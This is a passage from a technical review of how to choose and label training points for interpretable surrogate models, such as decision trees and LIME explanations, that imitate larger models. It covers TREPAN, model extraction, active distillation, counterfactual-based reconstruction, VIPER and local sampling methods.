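Starting the search at *p*ₒ = 1 could exaggerate the trend, because the search may stay near that value when no other does much better. But the starting point probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because the uniform share also rose with depth in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, where the searches began from random values.

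### The floor at zero

Ghose and Ravindran record a gain of zero when the tuned surrogates have a lower average test score than the ordinary ones, so none of the gains in the main results is negative. They argue that a longer search would eventually find the original distribution, and that a user can always keep the ordinary model. But a user has to choose between the models without knowing how they will do on new data.

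The floor also turns random variation into apparent improvement. Suppose tuning had no real effect, and the measured differences were −1%, 0% and +1% equally often. Their average would be 0%, or 0.33% with the floor. So gains of a fraction of a percent, like those for trees on the phishing data, are not evidence that the method helped.

The comparison also puts the method at a disadvantage, because the ordinary model learns from both the training and validation data (80% of each dataset), while the tuned model can learn from only the training data (60%). The final scores come from separate test data, so choosing the best of thousands of surrogates by validation score doesn't inflate them.

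A stricter comparison removes the floor and compares the tuned model with the model from the start of the search, which has the same data and training restrictions. If their validation scores don't differ significantly across the five runs, the gain counts as zero. Otherwise, the gain is the difference in their test scores, even if it is negative.

The largest gains barely change. For motor faults, the two-term linear model gains 257.6% instead of 259.3%. Many small gains disappear, and a few become losses. On an RNA dataset, with a random forest as the oracle, the gain falls from 2.8% to zero for trees of depth 2, and a gain of 0.5% becomes a loss of 0.02% for trees of depth 6. The evidence of any benefit also weakens for the largest trees.

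The reference model is sometimes easier to beat than the ordinary model because it learns from less data. For one-split trees that predict the type of forest cover, the gain rises from 146% to 342%. The percentage depends so heavily on a weak reference model that it is a poor measure of how good the tuned tree is.

### An oracle with different inputs

For trees, sampling by the oracle's uncertainty has not proved clearly better than sampling by tree depth. Ghose and Ravindran found that the oracle method had larger gains than density trees at 81% of the sizes tested for linear models and 67% for trees. But at each size, these figures count the better of two oracles' results against a single result for density trees. With only the boosted oracle, the figures are 75% and 47%.

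A clearer advantage is that the oracle and the surrogate can use different inputs. Ghose and Ravindran demonstrate this by predicting which of 18 nationalities a person has from their surname. The oracle is a recurrent neural network that reads the name letter by letter. The surrogate is a decision tree that checks whether the name contains particular sequences of one to three letters. The sampler can directly use the network's uncertainty about each name because it is a single number, whereas the network's internal workings would be of little use to the tree.

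The largest gain was 83% at depth 3, with another peak of 12% at depth 9. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can predict no more than eight of the 18 nationalities.

For example, the ordinary tree classified a name as Polish if it contained a "k" but no "v". The tuned tree did so if the name contained "ski" but neither "b" nor "kin".

| Tree of depth 3 | Share of "Polish" predictions that were correct | Share of Polish names found | F1 |
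|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0% | 85.7% | 5.8% |
| Tuned | 25.0% | 21.4% | 23.1% |

The ordinary rule is so broad that it also labels the Japanese name Konda as Polish. The tuned rule makes more understandable mistakes, mostly with Russian names such as Aivazovski, but it misses Polish names without "ski", such as Koziol, which the ordinary rule finds. Someone who wanted to find as many Polish names as possible might therefore prefer the ordinary tree, despite its lower F1. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they would fit a test set with only 14 Polish names, of which the ordinary tree found 12 and the tuned tree found three.

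### Comparison with specialized methods

Even if tuning the sample lets a small model beat an ordinary model of the same type, an algorithm designed for small models might do better still. Ghose tested this in *Data Selection* on three tasks. In one, the cluster explanation task described earlier, a CART tree trained on a tuned sample ranked between two specialized algorithms.

Another task used models that classify a new case by its similarity to stored examples, or *prototypes*. The ordinary version was a radial basis function network, a 1988 design in which nearby prototypes have more influence than distant ones. Its prototypes were the centres of clusters in the data. The tuned version used real training points drawn from a learned distribution. These points became part of the finished model, whereas a tree does not need its training sample after it has learned its splits.

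With 20 to 200 prototypes on five datasets, the tuned version was significantly better than the ordinary one. Two specialized methods, from 2014 and 2017, still had better average ranks. Ghose calls the tuned version competitive with the 2014 method because the difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.13), but this doesn't establish that they are equally good. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning, because the tuned version also replaced cluster centres with real points.

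The remaining task was to train random forests with the number of trees capped at two to ten and their depth at one to seven. Tuned forests ranked first and were significantly better than ordinary ones. The specialized competitors started with 100 trees and pruned them to the required number. These methods were not designed for trees with a depth limit, so, as Ghose acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how well they do in their intended use.

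Across the three tasks, learning the sampling distribution made old, general-purpose algorithms about as good as some newer, specialized ones. Ghose doesn't recommend replacing the specialized methods without further study, since some are also designed for other goals, such as shorter explanations. The search also needs some adjustment for each task. There is no widely accepted rule for when to stop Bayesian optimization, so Ghose chose the number of iterations by limited trial and error, settling on 2,000 for the cluster trees, 1,000 for the prototypes and 3,000 for the forests.

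## Training on the large model's own labels

An auditor can train a surrogate to imitate the oracle by using the oracle's predictions, which Ghose and Ravindran discard, as labels. With this oracle-labelled sampling, the auditor can also invent a loan application and label it immediately by running the oracle on it.

### Inventing points inside a tree

Invented points are most useful deep inside a decision tree, where few real ones remain. A tree with five levels of questions has up to 16 nodes at its last level. A lender with 10,000 loans would have about 625 loans per node there, but a hospital with 400 patients would have only 25 patients per node, too few to choose well among hundreds of possible questions.

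TREPAN, an early algorithm for describing a neural network as a decision tree, makes up the shortfall. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built it from these steps:

1. Label every training example with the network's prediction, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of examples that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is how often the leaf's label matches the network's prediction for them.
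3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, invent enough to reach that number. Draw each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data, but only allow values that satisfy every condition on the path to the leaf.
4. Label the invented examples with the network, and split the leaf with the question that best separates the predicted classes.
5. Invent more examples in each new branch. If the network almost certainly gives nearly all of them the same class, never split that branch again.
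6. Go back to step 2 until the tree has 15 questions or no leaf needs splitting.

The rule in step 2 prioritizes common mistakes. A leaf that receives 10% of the loans with 70% fidelity scores 0.03, while one that receives 2% with 50% fidelity scores 0.01. TREPAN splits the first leaf, even though that leaf already matches the network more often.

Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with ones that C4.5 had grown from the true labels. All figures are percentages on test data.

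| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees that learned from the network's labels were more accurate on all four datasets, and significantly so on all but the promoters. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 10 questions and C4.5 used 155. Some of that difference comes from TREPAN's more complicated questions, which can test, for example, whether at least two of three conditions hold. But these questions don't explain the accuracy, because ID2-of-3, which uses the same type of question but learns from true labels, was less accurate than TREPAN on every dataset. The experiment can't show whether the advantage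 comes from the network's labels, the invented examples or both.

We can also use these figures to calculate how many of the network's errors a surrogate repeats. On the votes, the network is wrong about 7.8% of members of Congress, the tree is wrong about 9.2%, and the two disagree about 4.1%. Because there are only two parties, the models always agree when both are wrong, so both are wrong about (7.8 + 9.2 − 4.1)/2, or roughly 6.5%, of members. The tree therefore repeats more than four fifths of the network's mistakes. By the same calculation, the promoter tree repeats only about two fifths of them, which is how it can match the true labels more often than it matches the network's.

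### More realistic inventions

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it may generate a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. The network will still label this applicant, and the tree may use one of its questions to reproduce that label. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, reduce this problem by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs and drawing new inputs from it. Each component of the mixture describes a cluster of similar cases, with its own mean and spread for every feature.

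To invent a point for a given node, their algorithm calculates how much of each component satisfies the conditions on the path. It chooses a component in proportion to that amount, then draws each feature from the part of the component's bell curve that the conditions allow. Suppose 70% of applicants belong to a cluster with a mean income of 30,000 and 30% to one with a mean of 60,000, both with a standard deviation of 10,000. For a node that only incomes above 50,000 reach, the calculation is:

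- lower-income cluster: 0.7 × 0.023 = 0.016
- higher-income cluster: 0.3 × 0.841 = 0.252

The algorithm therefore draws about 94% of the node's points from the higher-income cluster. An older method, born-again trees, draws points from the whole mixture and discards those that don't meet the node's conditions. It would keep 27% of the points in this example, but only about one in 700 after five independent conditions this strict, so the deepest nodes would again run short of points.

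The rest resembles ordinary tree-building. The oracle labels the invented points, and the algorithm makes the split that most reduces the mixing of predicted classes. It used 200 points per node for a simple control task and 1,000 for a medical one. As the number of points grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that unlimited data would give. Bastani and colleagues checked this by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes model and counting how many nodes matched between pairs. With 2,000 points per node, 52% matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 points, the figures were 67% and 25%.

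They measured fidelity as an F1 score, with the oracle's predictions in place of the true labels. Across three medical datasets, each with a random forest and a neural network as the oracle, their trees scored between 0.842 and 0.997. Trees from CART, which doesn't generate new points, scored between 0.818 and 0.967 and were worse in every case. The largest improvement, from 0.818 to 0.900, came on the smallest dataset, which had 97 patients. All three datasets had fewer than 600 records, so a lender with 10,000 records would probably gain less.

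A tree can have high fidelity to a model that predicts poorly. The random forest for diabetes risk had an F1 score of only 0.24 on the true outcomes, and a tree faithful to it is about as bad at predicting diabetes. The trees were still useful for an audit, because they helped the researchers find a confusion of cause and effect that a physician then confirmed.

Both algorithms direct new points to the parts of the tree that need them, without using an uncertainty score. An auditor could instead generate many inputs and keep those for which the oracle's predictions are least certain, but the benefit would depend on how useful the oracle's labels are at those points.

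### True labels and oracle labels at the same points

Suppose that loans with a certain set of features default 55% of the time. True labels for these loans split about 55 to 45, and a small sample can easily contain more repayments than defaults. The share of defaults among *n* of them has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/*n*), so it takes about 400 labels for the majority to stand two standard errors clear of one half. If the chance of default is *p*, the number is

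4*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)²

This comes to about 7 labels at *p* = 0.80, 100 at 0.60, 400 at 0.55 and 10,000 at 0.51. True labels therefore give the least information about which class is likelier at the points uncertainty sampling looks for. An oracle with the right probability gives the likelier class in a single label, even at 0.51. That label will be wrong for 45% of the loans in the first example, but no other prediction would be wrong less often.

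These numbers overstate the practical advantage. A tree pools many kinds of loan in each leaf, so it doesn't have to work out the right label for each kind separately. The oracle also learned its probabilities from true labels, so for the lender it provides a smoothed version of the facts already in the records and no new facts about borrowers.

The comparison reverses when the oracle is uncertain because it had too little training data. Suppose it was trained on only a handful of foreign-currency loans and gives them a 55% chance of default, when the real figure is 20%. It labels every one of them "default", and a thousand more queries would return the same wrong label. By the formula, about seven true labels would be enough to show that most of these loans are repaid. The lender should therefore prefer true labels wherever the oracle had little training data, but an auditor should keep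 the oracle's labels even there, including the wrong ones.

### What soft labels change

A *hard label* gives only the predicted class, and a *soft label* gives the oracle's probabilities. Hard labels hide how close the decision was, which can make the problem of uneven samples worse. In the earlier single-split example, the algorithm chose the better feature, *a*, as long as more than 18.5% of the sample came uniformly from all the data. The other feature, *b*, matched the true labels of the marked loans only 60% of the time, but it matches an oracle's hard labels for every one of them. If *u* is the uniform share, the two features now match the labels this often:

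- *a*: 0.5 + 0.45*u*
- *b*: 1 − 0.45*u*

The algorithm chooses *a* only if *u* is above 55.6%, three times the previous threshold. The hard labels turn a weak tendency into a perfect rule, which the tree is more likely to follow.

Soft labels bring the threshold back to 18.5%. A tree-building algorithm can use them by entering each loan twice, for example once as a default with weight 0.6 and once as a repayment with weight 0.4. On average, this is the same as training on true labels, but without the random variation. Soft labels also make small errors in the oracle's estimates less harmful. If the real chance of default is 0.52 and the oracle estimates 0.48, the hard label is the less likely class every time, while the soft label is off by only 0.04. For the foreign-currency loans, however, the soft label is still off by 0.35 because the oracle's probability is wrong.

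### Teachers that mislabel the hard cases

Most evidence on oracle labels comes from *knowledge distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The students are usually neural networks that aren't interpretable, but choosing training points for them is the same problem as choosing them for a surrogate.

Baykal, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Active Distillation*, study a teacher that learned from a small labelled set and now supplies soft labels for a much larger unlabelled one. Each query is expensive, so a natural policy is to query the points the student is least sure about. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a teacher that was 60.7% accurate and a student that was 49.4% accurate. The teacher was least accurate on the images where the student was least sure, as measured by its margin. Images that are hard for the student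 tend to be hard for the teacher too, so the policy collects wrong labels.

To see how much harm this did, Baykal and colleagues again took the images with the smallest margins, but only from those the teacher had labelled correctly. The student improved substantially. This is useful as a diagnosis but not as a method, because it requires the true labels. It also shows that soft labels don't fix the problem, because the students were already training on them. Photographs like these seldom have two defensible labels, so most of the teacher's errors probably reflect lack of knowledge. On noisy loan data, many of an oracle's apparent errors would be unavoidable, and excluding those points would help less.

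Their remedy assumes the worst about which labels are wrong. Suppose the teacher mislabels *m* of *n* points, and an adversary decides which ones after seeing the sampling probabilities. Correct labels earn the student's uncertainty about the point, *g*, and wrong ones incur a penalty proportional to *g*. The best defence is to sample only from the *k* points with the highest uncertainty, with probabilities proportional to 1/*g*. The right *k* maximizes

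[*k* − (2 − *m*/*n*)*m*] / (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₖ)

where *g*₁ is the highest uncertainty, *g*₂ the next highest, and so on. For five points, the chances of selection are:

| Student's uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One wrong label | 14% | 18% | 25% | 42% | 0% |

This is ordinary uncertainty sampling when the teacher is perfect. If one label in five is wrong, it never selects the easiest point, and it selects the easier of the other four more often than the harder ones. The chance of selection times the uncertainty is the same for each of those four, so an adversary does equal damage by corrupting any one of their labels.

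The method needs only the number of wrong labels, which Baykal and colleagues estimated from a small labelled sample. It produced more accurate students than margin sampling, entropy and random selection on four image collections, including one where the teacher was about 92% accurate. They report these gains in plots, without a table. The method should also work for a surrogate, since it only requires sorting the points by uncertainty, but the paper includes no experiments with small, readable models.

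### Boundaries that shift

Even an oracle that makes no mistakes can mislead a surrogate if its uncertain points all lie on one side of the boundary. This can happen when the points are *counterfactuals*, which are inputs changed just enough to flip the oracle's decision. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that an extra 10,000 in income would have secured the loan. An outsider can collect such explanations and use them to train a copy of the lender's model.

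Suppose the lender approves every applicant with an income of 50,000 or more. The outsider knows of rejected applicants with incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, each with a counterfactual of 50,000. Many algorithms place a boundary midway between the closest points of opposite classes, which gives 45,000. The copy then approves applicants between 45,000 and 50,000, whom the lender rejects. More counterfactuals don't help, because they are all 50,000. Only rejected applicants closer to the cutoff would move the boundary.

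Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, call this a decision boundary shift and correct it by changing the loss. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's probability of approval at a counterfactual toward 1, which moves the boundary back into the rejected region. Their loss penalizes the surrogate only when that probability is below a set level, usually 0.5, so raising it further doesn't reduce the loss.

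They tested the loss with 400 queries to neural networks that predicted income, reoffending, credit default and home-loan risk. When the surrogate had the same structure as the target, treating counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases gave 89% to 92% fidelity on test data, and the new loss gave 94% to 99%. On inputs spread evenly over the feature space, the new loss improved fidelity by one to seven percentage points.

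Giving every counterfactual a soft label of 0.5 did worse than the new loss, though it seems simpler. Most methods of generating counterfactuals overshoot the boundary, so many points lie well inside the approved region, where 0.5 is the wrong probability. With one method that aims for realistic counterfactuals, fidelity on home-loan data was no higher than 82% under either loss.

Boundary points also become less effective as the number of features grows. Dissanayake and Dutta analyse an idealized case in which the approved region is convex and each counterfactual is the closest possible one. The share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the target then shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)), where *n* is the number of counterfactuals and *d* the number of features. Halving the disagreement takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features, and about 24 million times as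 many with 50. Real boundaries may be simpler than this worst case, and in Dissanayake and Dutta's simulations the error fell faster than the formula predicts. The surrogates were all neural networks, but CART also places its cuts midway between neighbouring values, so a tree would be vulnerable to the same shift.

### Language models as teachers

The same problems arise in recent work that uses large language models as teachers, where each label costs money. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) trains a small text classifier and has a language model label only the texts the classifier is uncertain about. Always taking the most uncertain texts tends to select outliers, so the method accepts or rejects candidates partly at random. The paper also describes earlier methods that look for texts on which the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident. This combination makes sense given Baykal's results,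 because it avoids many of the texts that the teacher is likely to mislabel, provided that the teacher's confidence is calibrated.

Two papers on training students with few examples seem to disagree about whether points near the teacher's boundary help. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) first tests a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking crescents. A student trained on 20 random points copied the teacher's boundary poorly, but a student copied it much better when its training data included counterfactuals. In question answering, *COFFEQA* (2026) found that examples near the boundary, where the teacher only slightly prefers its answer to the alternatives, can make the student significantly worse.

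Both papers nevertheless recommend adding counterfactuals. An uncertain example by itself gives the student one answer, without showing that a small change would have produced another. Pairing it with its counterfactual puts one point on each side of the boundary, which limits where the boundary can go and avoids the one-sided shift. The theory in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* assumes that the teacher matches the true distribution of the data, so it does not cover a teacher that is wrong near its boundary.

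Uncertainty can also determine which parts of a text the student learns from. In one version of *ESLM* (2025), a small language model imitates a larger one only on high-risk tokens, the words or word fragments that are hardest for the small model to predict. This saves computation and data, but because it selects tokens only by the student's uncertainty, it doesn't protect against the teacher's errors on those tokens.

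### Weighting by the cost of a mistake

Uncertain decisions can be unimportant. When a video game offers three equally good moves, an oracle's uncertainty is at a maximum, but training a surrogate to predict which one the oracle chooses doesn't help it play better.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built an algorithm called VIPER around this observation. It turns a neural network that controls a game or machine into a decision tree. For many such networks, there is an estimate of the total future reward after each possible action. VIPER gives each state of the game the weight

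value of the oracle's action − value of the worst action

The table applies this to three states in the game Pong, with invented values. The last column gives the gap between the two best actions, which a margin score would use.

| State | Up | Down | Stay | VIPER weight | Gap between best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only moving up will save the point | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
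| Only moving up will lose the point | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A sampler that favoured small gaps would choose the first and third states equally often, although the first doesn't matter. VIPER ignores the first state and gives the other two the same weight. The weight is still crude, because in the third state it penalizes a tree that stays when the oracle moves down, although both actions are equally good.

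VIPER builds on an earlier method called DAgger, which deals with another difficulty. A tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the oracle would never have reached, and the tree needs training for those too. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

1. Play several games, using the oracle in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label every state in these games with the oracle's action, and add them to the collection from earlier rounds.
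3. Draw a training sample from the collection, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Train a new tree on the sample with CART.

After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

DAgger without the weights treats all disagreements with the oracle alike, and Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. In a corridor game that lasts *T* steps, one tree always goes left and another always goes right. The first has far higher fidelity because it matches the oracle at every step except the turn toward the prize, but missing that turn gives it a score of zero. The second hardly ever matches the oracle, yet it reaches a different prize worth almost as much as the best one.

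On a version of Pong that supplies the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. For a nearly perfect score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Balancing a pole on a cart took a tree of three nodes (one question and two answers). For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes but still earned slightly less reward than the network.

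A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to follow but small enough for software to check. In a simplified Pong game, a proof tool found a starting position from which a 31-node tree would miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to fix this, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the oracle well, because VIPER tries to imitate the oracle instead of looking for the best tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but don't perform as well as trees of their size can.

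The same weighting applied to ordinary two-class problems reverses uncertainty sampling. If a loan has a 55% chance of default, predicting repayment is wrong 55% of the time and predicting default is wrong 45% of the time, so choosing the worse prediction lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. At a 95% chance of default, it lowers accuracy by 90 points. This gap between the two probabilities equals one minus margin uncertainty, so the least certain loans get the lowest weight. In the single-split example, weighting the hard labels by the gap brings the required uniform share back down from 55.6% to 18.5%, just as soft labels do.

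Uncertain points can still be useful. The arguments for uncertainty sampling concern which loans help an imperfect algorithm place its boundary, not how much accuracy depends on each loan. A lender can target uncertain loans to help place the boundary and still use soft labels, so that near-ties aren't treated as clear-cut cases.

### Comparing the two kinds of label directly

A direct test would be to train the same small model twice on the same uncertain points, once with true labels and once with the oracle's. None of these studies does this. Ghose and Ravindran train their surrogates only on true labels. TREPAN's comparison with ID2-of-3 changes both the labels and the training points.

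Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *PCoreSet*. They added a large vision-language model's predictions to the training of small image classifiers. Across 11 datasets, this improved results for each of the several methods they used to choose which images to label, with an average improvement of 29.07% on ImageNet. The classifiers also trained on labels from an annotator, so the experiment shows that the large model's predictions add useful information when labels are scarce. It does not show which kind of label is better for a small tree when the lender already has both.

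The table lists the main variants, including those that use true labels.

| Variant | Source of uncertainty | Source of labels | Aim | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The small model itself | Annotator | Accuracy with few labels | Never queries regions where the model is confidently wrong |
| Supervised uncertainty sampling | Oracle | True labels | Accuracy | Leaves out easy points and collects noisy ones |
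| Learned sampling distribution | Oracle | True labels | Accuracy at a fixed size | Long search, with little gain for larger models |
| TREPAN and model extraction | None; the tree's structure directs sampling | Oracle | Fidelity | Invented inputs may be unrealistic |
| Training on counterfactuals | Oracle's boundary | Oracle | Fidelity | One-sided points shift the boundary |
| Active distillation | Student | Oracle, usually soft labels | Accuracy with few queries | Oracle is often wrong where the student is unsure |
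| Robust active distillation | Student, adjusted for the oracle's error rate | Oracle, soft labels | Accuracy despite wrong labels | Needs some true labels to estimate the error rate |
| VIPER | None; the cost of the worst action sets the weight | Oracle's actions | Reward | Poor results if no small tree can imitate the oracle |

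## Surrogates that explain a single prediction

A tree that imitates an oracle well across all applicants can still be wrong about a particular applicant who wants to know why the lender rejected them. A *local surrogate* imitates the oracle only for inputs similar to one chosen input, the *instance*. It can be very simple because it doesn't have to imitate the whole model. Building one requires choosing which inputs around the instance to query the oracle on.

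### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain the oracle's prediction for one loan application, LIME takes these steps:

1. Create many perturbed copies of the application by changing its feature values at random.
2. Run the oracle on each copy and record the probability of approval.
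3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the instance and *σ*, the *kernel width*, controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Select a few features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model to the probabilities using only those features, minimizing the weighted squared error.

The coefficients are the explanation. LIME creates the copies by leaving out random words in text or greying out patches in images. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

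LIME's neighbourhood can be much less local than its name suggests. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) explains that, for tables of numbers, LIME's software draws the new values from a normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset, wherever the instance lies. The default kernel width is 0.75√*d*, where *d* is the number of features. Suppose the lender's 50 features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the applicant is average on all of them. The squared distance to a random copy is then about 50, while *σ*² is about 28. Roughly two thirds of the copies get weights between 0.12 and 0.24, so the closest copies get little extra weight. The result is close to a single linear model for all applicants.

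### A neighbourhood with only one class

Shrinking the neighbourhood causes a different problem. Suppose the oracle gives every applicant who earns 50,000 or more a 90% probability of approval. Below that, the probability is 10%, or 5% for anyone who has missed a payment. A rejected applicant earns 20,000, and all the perturbed copies have incomes between 15,000 and 25,000.

The oracle rejects every copy, so a surrogate that always predicts rejection has 100% fidelity in this neighbourhood, even though it does not show the income cutoff at 50,000. Fitting the surrogate to the oracle's probabilities instead helps only a little. It gives missed payments a coefficient of −0.05 and income a coefficient of zero, which correctly describes how the probability varies near 20,000. But this applicant would get a loan with a higher income, not with a clean payment record.

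### Sampling around the nearest boundary

Laugel and colleagues therefore moved the neighbourhood to the boundary. Their method, LS, generates points in a growing sphere around the instance until the oracle assigns one to a different class. It then draws training points uniformly from a second sphere, centred on the closest point of the other class, labels them with the oracle and fits the surrogate. In the income example, this second sphere would include incomes on both sides of 50,000, and income would dominate the explanation.

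To compare methods, they defined *local fidelity* as the surrogate's agreement with the oracle on points drawn uniformly from a sphere around the instance. They measured agreement by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test sphere is centered on the instance, while LS draws its training data from around a point on the boundary.

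The oracles were random forests with 200 trees, trained on four public datasets. The test sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset, and the radius for training LS was 30% of that distance. The table gives average local fidelity on the test sets.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a tuned kernel width | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
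| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width closed little of the gap, so the centre of the neighbourhood seems to matter more than its width. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, though, tuning nearly closed the gap, raising local fidelity from 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 for LS. The measure also suits a boundary method, because AUC measures only how well a surrogate separates the two classes and is undefined in a sphere that contains one class. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a test radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem.

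*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method, BorderLIME, on neural networks for three income and credit datasets. BorderLIME searches outward from the instance in a few random directions until the predicted class changes, then runs LIME at the closest point where this happens. Its explanations matched the network's predictions around the instance at least as often as LIME's did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because far from the boundary a surrogate can get a perfect score by giving every nearby point the instance's predicted class.

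Random directions are also a poor way to find the nearest boundary when there are many features. If a flat boundary lies one unit away and depends on only one of 50 features, the best of five random directions typically crosses it about six units away. Even the best of 1,000 crosses it more than two units away. If the boundary is curved, the surrogate may then describe a part of it that is barely relevant to the applicant.

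### The boundary or the instance

The choice of centre depends on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs a surrogate centred on the decision boundary, while a developer who wants to know why the score is 0.05 and not 0.10 needs one centred on the instance, even if every nearby point is a rejection.

A large enough neighbourhood centred on the instance can include the boundary, but a simple surrogate may then no longer fit. *Understanding surrogate explanations* describes this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and *coverage*, the size of the region the surrogate represents. Reducing coverage allows a simpler surrogate to reach the same fidelity, but an explanation that holds only in a tiny region is of little use.

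In the same paper, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to a neural network's predictions in spheres of different radii around one instance. The coefficient of one feature was positive in the largest sphere and negative in smaller ones. An applicant could therefore be told that a feature counted for or against them, depending on a radius they never saw. They then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on 200 points. As the radius grew, fidelity fell and the surrogates varied slightly more. The researchers recommend examining a range of radii instead of trusting one.

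US-LIME, a 2024 method, is designed to combine both aims. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) describes it as generating many points and keeping those close to both the instance and the oracle's boundary. This is the local counterpart of training a surrogate on the points where the oracle is least certain, using the oracle's own predictions as labels.

Shrestha and colleagues' own method samples points directly from the region around the instance that LIME weights most heavily, and replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a piecewise linear one. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same sampling but keeps the linear surrogate. Averaged over their tests, LEMON's error in reproducing the oracle's probabilities was 47% lower than LIME's, and the piecewise model's was 65% lower. Much of the improvement therefore came from querying the oracle near the instance,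 without using uncertainty. The test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood as the training points, so these results don't show which method describes the boundary best.

### Querying where the surrogate is unsure

Querying an oracle may be slow or cost money. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier, and most local methods give no guidance on how many queries are enough. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents BayesLIME, which addresses both problems by estimating the uncertainty of each coefficient.

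With the same points and weights, BayesLIME gives the same coefficients as LIME but adds a range of plausible values for each. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the desired width, so halving the range takes about four times as many. The number also varies between inputs. For images of the digit 4, reaching the loosest precision that Slack and colleagues tested took from 200 to 5,000 queries.

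*Focused sampling* uses these estimates to choose the queries. After a small random batch, it generates a pool of candidates and calculates how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each candidate *z*:

predictive variance = *s*² × (1 + *z*ᵀ*Vz*) × *N*/(*N* − 2)

Here *N* is the number of queries so far, *s*² measures how badly the linear model fits, and the matrix *V* describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The method draws the next batch at random, strongly favouring candidates with high variance, then refits the surrogate and repeats.

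*N* and *s*² are the same for every candidate, so only *z*ᵀ*Vz* affects the uncertainty ranking. *V* depends on where the earlier points were, not on what the oracle predicted there, so focused sampling fills gaps in the data without targeting the oracle's boundary. In the income example, it would spread its queries more efficiently between 15,000 and 25,000, but the surrogate would still miss the cutoff.

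Slack and colleagues measured how many fewer queries focused sampling needs than random sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, using explanations from 10,000 random queries as the reference. Focused sampling came within a set distance of the reference after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. With about 1,000 queries, the explanations were nearly identical to the reference, so focused sampling did not lead the surrogate to a different explanation. If the oracle is strongly curved near the instance, the plausible ranges for the coefficients still shrink toward zero width, even though the coefficients describe the oracle badly.

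Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that focused sampling ignores a candidate's distance from the instance. Their method, EAGLE, chooses the candidates with the highest value of

closeness weight × *z*ᵀ*Vz*

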